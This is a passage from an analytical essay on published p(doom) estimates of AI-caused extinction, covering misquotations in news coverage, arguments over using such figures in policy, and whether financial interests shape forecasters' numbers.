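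News coverage also mixed up the two men's dates. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives a chance of more than 10% that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade", which combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline. The article itself has the correct wording, "within the next decade". Shendruk's 2030 date for Hubinger's forecast may come from the same confusion. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030, and the figure should be lower still for someone who thinks today's models are fairly safe.

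Smaller changes can matter too. Financial Express puts quotation marks around a "greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans", although Hubinger had written "could" in one sentence and the number in the next. Read literally, the combined phrase gives the probability that AI killing everyone is possible, rather than the probability that it will happen. Axios weakened the claim in its explainer on how AI could kill us all, where the researchers acknowledge a "non-zero chance". Nearly everyone would accept that, whereas Hubinger had put the chance above 10%.

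People also sometimes attribute an interviewer's number to the person being interviewed. Some people online say that Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, has a p(doom) of about 10%. The source is Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, in which Fridman says that his own p(doom) is about 10% and then asks Pichai for his. Pichai doesn't give one. He says that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high" but that he is optimistic, because if p(doom) were high, all of humanity would at some point unite to prevent it. Because the episode carries Pichai's name, anyone who searches the transcript for "p(doom)" and copies the nearest number could easily attribute it to him.

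Pichai's real answer would be hard to put in a list because it already assumes that people will respond. The forecast by the founder of 15.ai makes the same assumption.

Lists also differ on Kokotajlo's estimate, with some giving 70–80% and others around 20%. The lower figure doesn't fit his 2023 remark that people who put doom below about 20% are "very unreasonable". Someone may have mistaken that threshold for his estimate. More likely, they confused him with Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and whose estimate is around 20%. The two worked together on the forecast AI 2027 and discussed it in a joint interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where a listener could have attributed Alexander's number to Kokotajlo.

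A correct number can be listed with the wrong date. Shane Legg gave his 5–50% in a 2011 interview on LessWrong, long before large language models existed, but one list dates it to May 2025, which is when somebody looked up the source. Readers who see it beside his current job title at Google DeepMind will naturally assume it is his current opinion.

Two reports can give different numbers without either being simply wrong. In 2023, headlines on the same day gave Christiano's estimate as 10–20% and as 50%. The lower figure, in Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023), was for an AI takeover in which many or most people die. The higher figure was for "doom", in a newspaper that also called him the creator of ChatGPT.

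### Kapoor and Narayanan's case against the numbers

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that policymakers shouldn't base policy on a researcher's p(doom), even if it is quoted accurately and is a sincere credence. They repeat the argument in 2026 because, as they write in the preface to the repost on AI as Normal Technology, p(doom) now drives public debate more than ever, while the estimates are no more rigorous than they were in 2024. They object that expressing vague intuitions as percentages makes them look more solid, though they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

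Kapoor and Narayanan go through the ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic. One is to count similar cases. A car insurer's estimate of a customer's risk might change by 20% depending on which set of past drivers it uses, which is accurate enough for selling insurance. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that none of these is evidence about whether someone can build superintelligence or keep control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers counting deaths caused by AI so far. There are too few for a good trendline, and any line would probably point to a very low risk of extinction, but only from current AI.

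A forecaster could also base an estimate on theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids larger than any that people have seen hit the Earth, because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Researchers have tried something similar for AI by estimating how much computation a human brain does and when computers will match it. Kapoor and Narayanan call the assumptions behind this far shakier than those about asteroids, and the method doesn't address the risk of losing control of AI.

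That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to tell apart from it on a graph. Kapoor and Narayanan read the participants' written explanations and found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might engage in, such as that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

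Kapoor and Narayanan argue that track records, which could in principle show which forecasters to believe, can't reveal a habit of overestimating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters. One always knows the true probability of an event. The other does too, but never gives a probability below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Kapoor and Narayanan calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score.

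This conclusion is too strong, because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so that a lot of luck hides a small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, as people do in a tournament, most of the luck cancels out and about 80,000 questions are enough. If all the questions are about events with a true chance below 1%, it takes roughly 800. Extreme cases are even simpler to test. Someone who gives 1% to each of 500 unrelated events expects about five of them to happen, and if she is right, the chance that none do is only 0.7%. A patient organiser could therefore find out who exaggerates small risks. But nobody could find out this way whether skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to extinction by AI, which is the more important part of their objection.

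Kapoor and Narayanan also suspect that the scoring pushes estimates up. On some platforms, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so they think an unsure forecaster does best to answer near the top of her range. Her best answer is actually the average. If she is equally torn between 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the average is 3.7%, which is well above the middle value but is the right number to use in a decision. That gap is a reason to ask for her whole range, but it isn't evidence that she is exaggerating.

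The advice to trust superforecasters over AI experts, if anyone, also has less support now, because the two groups were about equally accurate on the tournament's short-term questions.

Their least statistical argument is about legitimacy. They argue that in a liberal democracy, a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A law against releasing powerful AI models openly would burden many companies and researchers, who could fairly ask for the reason. An expert's feeling that p(doom) is about 10% would not be much of a reason, even if the expert is sincere and consistent.

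### Can a government do without a number?

In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (Doom Debates, 2024), Liron Shapira accused Kapoor and Narayanan of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. This isn't quite fair to their essay. They largely agree with Scott Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event, and they object to governments using such forecasts but not to companies doing so.

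A better reply is Shapira's point that nobody can opt out of having credences, because it applies to governments too. Suppose a policy costs *C* and would remove a share *r* of the risk, and a catastrophe would cost *H*. On average the policy is worth having if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*r* × *H*).

A minister who turns the policy down therefore acts as if *p* were below that threshold, whether or not she has ever thought of a number. Her decision shows only which side of the threshold she is acting on, and she may have other reasons for it, such as thinking that the policy won't work or that it is unfair to the people who would pay for it.

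The formula also shows when a rough estimate is enough. A researcher who commented on a newsletter by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggests starting with the thresholds, because people only care about p(doom) in connection with particular decisions. Take two imaginary policies:

- A rule that makes AI companies report dangerous incidents costs 0.01% of what a catastrophe would cost and removes a tenth of the risk. The threshold is 0.0001/0.1 = 0.1%.
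- A long ban on training more powerful models costs 5% of what a catastrophe would cost and removes half of the risk. The threshold is 0.05/0.5 = 10%.

Someone at 2%, someone at 17% and the median superforecaster at 0.38% should all support the reporting rule, even though their estimates vary by a factor of 45. Only the person at 17% should support the ban, because its threshold lies between 2% and 17%. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is strong here, because the ban would cost a great deal, the case for it depends on which estimate is right, and nobody can show which is.

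The argument from rough ranges also fails if *H* has no limit. Some people count the loss of everyone who might otherwise have lived, which makes the harm of extinction almost infinite and the threshold almost zero. Any of the probabilities 17%, 2% and one in a trillion would then justify the ban. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternity in hell outweighs everything else. A defender of rough estimates therefore has to set and state a limit on *H*.

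Someone also has to estimate *r*, and a reader of the original essay pointed out that this may be harder than estimating *p*. With asteroids, one can work out the danger if people do nothing, and then how much a deflection programme would help. AI has no clear "do nothing" case, as Christiano also warned when he gave his figures for "no effort". People can still compare two definite policies without agreeing on what doing nothing would mean, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here. But a minister could not decide what to do from an exact p(doom) alone.

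Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is weakest where they recommend policies of their own. They write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, asked how they could know that. Nobody can be confident that a policy raises a risk that nobody can estimate. They partly answer this in a footnote, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That rule is reasonable for a court or a parliament, and it may be enough to defeat a ban, but it doesn't show that the ban would be dangerous.

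They would like governments to choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander agreed, but thought the policies should also do good on balance if the risk is high. The reporting rule might pass both tests, and a minister could adopt it without asking anyone for a p(doom). The ban fails the first test, and relying on the reporting rule alone may fail the second. When the minister has to choose between the ban and the reporting rule alone, more percentages won't help her much. She would do better to ask the researchers who answered 2% and 17% what they think would happen and why.

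## Checking for financial interests

Many people suspect that those who profit from AI play down its dangers. If so, people who stand to gain from AI development would give a lower p(doom) and a higher p(hope) than people who don't. That difference could have several causes. Money might change what people believe or what they admit to, or people who already think AI is safe might be the ones who invest in it.

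### What the surveys measured

Nobody seems to have published a study that compares researchers' estimates with their pay or shareholdings. The nearest substitute is a comparison by type of employer. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% in both industry and academia. Researchers in industry were slightly more hopeful about high-level machine intelligence. Their medians were 12.75% for an "extremely good" outcome and 30% for one that was good on balance, compared with 10% and 25% among academics. So the survey gives a little support to the claim as it applies to p(hope), but none as it applies to p(doom).

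Groups can have equal medians and still differ, because so many people answer 5%. The categories are also crude. "Industry" includes both an engineer with shares in OpenAI and one who plans delivery routes for a supermarket, and a professor may also own shares or consult for a company.

Career length is another rough proxy for financial interest, since someone who has spent 20 years in a field has a lot to lose if the public turns against it. According to AI Impacts, 57.8% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share was 54.4% among people with at least five years in their field, 51.4% with at least ten and 48% with at least 20. That fits the claim, but experienced researchers may also be less worried because they have seen earlier predictions about AI fail. Among researchers with more than 10,000 citations, whom companies presumably pay best, the share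 was 56.3%, almost the same as for all respondents.

However, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, including seven at frontier AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI could improve itself explosively. If money simply made people play down what AI might do, we would expect the company researchers to be more sceptical.

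However, people who expect rapid progress don't necessarily expect doom, and they have an obvious reason to join a frontier company. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those 25 came through recommendations or professional contacts. Krueger himself has given a p(doom) of 75%.

### Thirty-nine named estimates

The claimed correlation is an observation from public statements, without data on holdings. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart accompanying a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, marks leaders and co-founders of frontier AI companies as having a conflict of interest. The chart includes a note that this is "not an accusation of dishonesty".

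The table below sorts a longer online list, as it stood in late 2026, into finer categories. For the medians, a range counts as its midpoint, and a limit such as "above 80%" counts as 80%. Geoffrey Hinton's figure is his all-things-considered view.

| Group | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, executives and investors | Marc Andreessen (investor) 0%; Benjamin Mann (Anthropic) 0–10%; Dario Amodei (Anthropic) 10–25%; Elon Musk (xAI) 10–30%; Shane Legg (Google DeepMind) 5–50%; Emad Mostaque (Stability AI) 50%; Sam Altman (OpenAI) and Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) "above 0%" | 19%, without Altman and Hassabis |
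| Employees | Evan Hubinger (Anthropic) above 10%; Jan Leike (Anthropic) 10–90% | 30% |
| Former employees and executives | Yann LeCun (Meta) below 0.01%; Hinton (Google) 10–20%; Emmett Shear (OpenAI) 5–50%; Paul Christiano (OpenAI) 50%; Geoffrey Irving (OpenAI, Google DeepMind) 50%; Daniel Kokotajlo (OpenAI) 70–80%; David Duvenaud (Anthropic) 85% | 50% |
| No known stake: AI safety researchers and campaigners | David Krueger 75%; Dan Hendrycks above 80%; Andrew Critch 85%; Connor Leahy above 90%; Max Tegmark above 90%; Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%; Roman Yampolskiy at least 99.9% | 90% |
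| No known stake: everyone else | Grady Booch (software engineer) about 0%; 15 (software engineer) below 1%; Destiny (streamer) 5%; Casey Newton (journalist) 5%; William MacAskill (philosopher) 1–10%; Nate Silver (statistician) 5–10%; Lex Fridman (podcaster) 10%; Toby Ord (philosopher) 10%; Kevin Roose (journalist) 5–15%; Vitalik Buterin (Ethereum) 12%; Lina Khan (former regulator) 15%; Yoshua Bengio (computer scientist) 20%; Scott Aaronson (computer scientist) 5–50%; Holden Karnofsky (former grant-maker) 10–90%; Zvi Mowshowitz (writer) 70% | 10% |

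The 22 people in the last two rows have a median of 17.5%, almost the same as the 19% for founders, executives and investors. Without the safety researchers and campaigners, the others have a median of 10%, which is lower than the founders'. The claim looks right only if one compares founders with people who have left AI companies or who warn about AI for a living. Booch and LeCun are about as low as Andreessen, who gives 0%, and Mostaque gives 50%, so comparing only Andreessen with Yudkowsky, who is above 95%, may give the false impression that money explains the difference.

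None of this is good evidence against the claim either. Altman and Hassabis gave no figure, and depending on theirs, the median for founders, executives and investors could be anything from 11% to 24%. Christiano is counted at 50%, his figure for an irreversibly ruined future. Using his 22% for an AI takeover instead would lower the median for former employees from 50% to 27.5%.

The other entries answer different questions. Irving's 50% assumes that someone creates superintelligence, while Hubinger's 10% is for extinction within a decade. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which could happen without everyone dying. The list has no column for p(hope), so nobody can use it to test that half of the claim.

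People also change jobs. LeCun has since left Meta, but he worked there when he gave his estimate in 2024. Counting him as an employee lowers the employees' median from 30% to 10%. Aaronson spent two years at OpenAI and Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, but the list mentions neither job. 15 and Leahy both founded AI projects, and a stricter classification would count them as founders. That wouldn't change the median, because one gave a very low estimate and the other a very high one.

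The most serious weakness of such a list is that it includes only people who are well known and willing to give a number in public, which leaves out thousands of company employees. Former employees attract attention mostly when they leave with a warning. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 because he thought the company's safety culture was broken. Yet Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, notes that Robinson isn't very worried about existential risk. Robinson isn't on the list, and his number might be low if he were.

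The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives extinction at least a 10% chance. These interviews don't fill the gap, though. SMARTmania reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are over-represented.

### Does money lower the number?

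An employee with valuable shares has a financial motive to believe that her work is safe. If she concludes that it is too dangerous, resigning will cost her a lot of money and hardly change the risk to humanity. Believing that the work is safe therefore benefits her, even though she would die with everyone else if she were wrong.

Altman's public statements fit this explanation. The Obsolete Newsletter, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, traces them from February 2015, when he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023, when OpenAI was far larger, he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. His September 2024 essay on AI didn't mention extinction. Lovely thinks pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators is the most likely reason for such changes, though he acknowledges that executives may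 have changed their minds as the technology developed. Altman never gave a number in these statements, so we can't tell whether his p(doom) fell.

Lovely saw the same change of emphasis in Amodei, who published a long essay in October 2024 about how good a world with advanced AI could be. Since then, while his company was becoming more valuable, Amodei has given his 25% estimate and, in September 2026, called for slower AI development. The simple version of the explanation therefore doesn't fit him well. He could also have a high p(hope) along with his p(doom), as many respondents to the AI Impacts survey did.

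People may also keep their worries to themselves. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, including about human extinction (Semafor, *AI workers warn that companies are silencing their concerns*, 2024). A report for the US State Department, published that year, drew on conversations with more than 200 experts. Its co-author Jeremie Harris told TIME for *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* that many company employees feared losing their influence over decisions if they spoke out. Such an employee could have a p(doom) of 30% and never state it publicly.

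Optimism about AI could also lead people to invest in it. Andreessen runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and an investor who puts the risk at zero has no reason to hold back. If he had thought it was 50%, he might have funded other companies. His investments may have shaped his 0% estimate, or his estimate may have shaped his investments. Both explanations fit equally well, and we can't tell which is right from a number he gave after investing. Groups can also differ without any financial interest, because people's views can affect which careers they choose and which events they attend. Kestin and Soares think self-selection is part of the reason their Harvard audience started out so much more worried than AI researchers.

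### Does fear sell?

Some critics of AI companies think executives instead have a financial incentive to talk about extinction. They argue that such talk makes the companies' products seem very powerful, or that it frightens politicians into focusing on distant dangers and leaving today's products alone.

Lovely tested this by looking at what the heads of the largest technology companies say. If talk of extinction were good for business, he reasoned, most of them would engage in it. In late 2024, Musk was the only one who explicitly called AI an existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called it overhyped, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training large models, had compared AI to a microwave oven. One book on the industry reports Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to persuade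 him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world.

This is decent evidence that trillion-dollar companies don't expect to profit from alarm, but weaker evidence about start-ups. A large company with products to protect has a lot to fear from regulation, while a start-up needs to persuade investors and engineers that it is working on the most important technology in history. A commenter on Lovely's article suggested that Altman used the risk to win support for OpenAI, then stopped talking about it when safety became bad for profits. Lovely largely agreed that this might have happened, although he guessed that Altman believed what he said in 2015.

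Alarm about AI could also help companies hire. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the doomsday arguments science fiction. He says in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* that they help frontier companies "recruit certain types of folks". If he is right, some employees sincerely give high numbers because the companies attracted people who already believed in the danger.

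Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale lists "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors. Official documents like this don't settle the matter, because companies that sell shares to the public have a legal reason to mention anything that could go wrong, and a list of risk factors contains no probabilities.

Anthropic's lobbying is more informative about what the company wants. Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic circulated a draft federal law under which the government could halt the training of a model only by going to court, and each order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also stop states from requiring companies to publish their safety plans or report incidents. Wiblin thinks it is unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a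 year would be enough for a court order. A company might write a law like this because it was using fear to get rules it could accept, or because its leaders sincerely believe in the risk and trust themselves more than the government. So the draft is weak evidence about whether Amodei believes his 25% estimate, though it is a good reason to distrust Anthropic's advice on regulation.

### Interests on the worried side

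A safety researcher's job and reputation can depend on other people taking the risk seriously. If everyone agreed that p(doom) was one in a million, grants would disappear and few people would buy books about extinction. The usual reply, that safety researchers could earn more by building AI, is a fair answer about money for many of them, but it doesn't address reputation. Someone whose friends, employer and readers know him for a p(doom) of 90% will find it awkward to announce that it is now 5%.

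These interests can extend to research on p(doom) itself. Soares co-wrote the study of how his own Harvard talk changed people's estimates, and Krueger, who campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, co-wrote the study of what company researchers and academics think. This doesn't mean anything is wrong with the results, but readers should know about it, just as they should know if a company paid for a study that found its product safe.

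The argument from careers gives no reason to believe one side over the other, because it applies equally to both. One can accuse safety researchers of exaggerating danger because their jobs depend on it, or developers of playing it down because their jobs depend on safety. One could say the same about people who inspect nuclear power stations and people who run them.

### Why a correlation wouldn't show who is wrong

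If a perfect survey found a median p(doom) of 5% among people with shares in AI companies and 20% among everyone else, the true risk could still be 1%, 5%, 20% or 60%. The shareholders might be deceiving themselves, or they might have invested because they understood the technology better. Even if money had lowered their estimates, 20% could still be wrong, because the other group could have biases of its own.

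A biased statement is weak evidence for what it asserts, but it isn't evidence for the opposite. Imagine a listener who thinks it equally likely that the risk is low or high, and an executive who would call it low 90% of the time if it were low and 80% of the time if it were high. When the executive calls it low, the listener should move only from 50% to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

in favour of low risk. If the executive calls it high instead, the probability of high risk becomes 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 67%. The surprising answer is more informative because it goes against the speaker's interest.

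This is why people pay attention when the head of an AI company gives 25%. But the calculation works only if the listener knows which answer is against the speaker's interest. If alarm helps to sell the product, an executive might call the risk high just as often whether it is high or low, and the listener should stay at 50%.

### A better test

A researcher who wanted to settle the matter would have to ask everyone the same question, such as the probability of human extinction from AI by the end of 2100, and a matching question about a good outcome. People would answer anonymously and report their holdings, including options and a partner's shares, in broad bands such as none, up to a year's pay, or more. The researcher would then repeat the survey every year and record who had changed jobs.

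The competing explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | When someone joins an AI company | Anonymous answer compared with public one |
|---|---|---|
| Money changes beliefs | Falls | About the same |
| Optimists choose AI companies | Was already low and stays low | About the same |
| Employees hide their worries | Stays the same in private | Higher |
| Companies profit from alarm | Stays the same in private | Lower |

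Similarly, if a career in safety raises people's estimates, they should go up after someone takes a safety job, not before.

A comparison at a single time needs a lot of people. On the general extinction question in 2023, the standard deviation of the answers was 23 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of five points between shareholders and everyone else, at the usual 5% significance level, a survey would need about

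2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 23² / 5² ≈ 330

people in each group. The list of 39 names has eight founders, executives and investors.

A study that follows the same people over time needs far fewer participants, because most of the variation in estimates comes from lasting differences between people. If people's answers a year apart have a correlation of 0.8, the changes have a standard deviation of about 14.5 points, and around 66 people who join a company would be enough to detect an average change of five points. The researcher would also need a larger comparison group of people who stayed in their jobs, since news about AI shifts everyone's estimates.

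The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel would suit this test, although its published results don't group the experts by financial holdings. The panel had 339 experts when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) described it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. If one in 20 joined an AI company each year, the test would gain about 17 people a year and take about four years.

Researchers who join an AI company gain a financial interest in it, but they may also see unreleased models and talk to different colleagues, either of which could change their estimates for good reasons. A stock-market listing would help to separate the effect of money from the effect of knowledge, because it can make employees' shares much easier to sell, and perhaps far more valuable, without teaching them anything about AI. If the p(doom) estimates of employees with shares dropped just after a listing,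 while those of colleagues without shares stayed the same, money would be the first explanation to consider.

Anonymity is hard to guarantee for the people of most interest. So few people have co-founded a frontier company that a line reading "co-founder, shares worth billions" could identify a respondent. The researcher would have to publish results for large groups only, and might never learn much about founders in particular.

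### What to ask and what to disclose

An interviewer can't wait four years for the results. In one of Palisade's interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers to be wary of what she says because the company pays her, an admission that Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* calls rare. Her candour is useful, but viewers still don't know whether to adjust her views up or down, or by how much. A few more questions would help:

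An interviewer can check for financial interests by asking the researcher six questions: "Who pays you now, and which AI companies or AI safety organisations have paid you before?" "Do you or your partner own shares or options in an AI company, and are they worth more than a year of your pay?" "Do you have a book, a fund, a grant application or a campaign that would do better if people thought the risk was high, or low?" "Has anyone asked you to sign an agreement that limits what you can say about this?" "What number did you give before you took your current job, and if it has changed, why?" "Would you give the same number if nobody could trace it to you?"

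The interviewer should publish the answers next to the number, and disclose the same things about the programme: who sponsors it, what the host has invested in, and what the host's own p(doom) is. For an imaginary guest, the note might read:

> "Dr Lee thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. She worked for an AI company from 2022 to 2025 and still owns shares in it worth more than a year's pay. She says she would have answered 15% before she joined. Our sponsor sells AI software. Our host's estimate is 30%."
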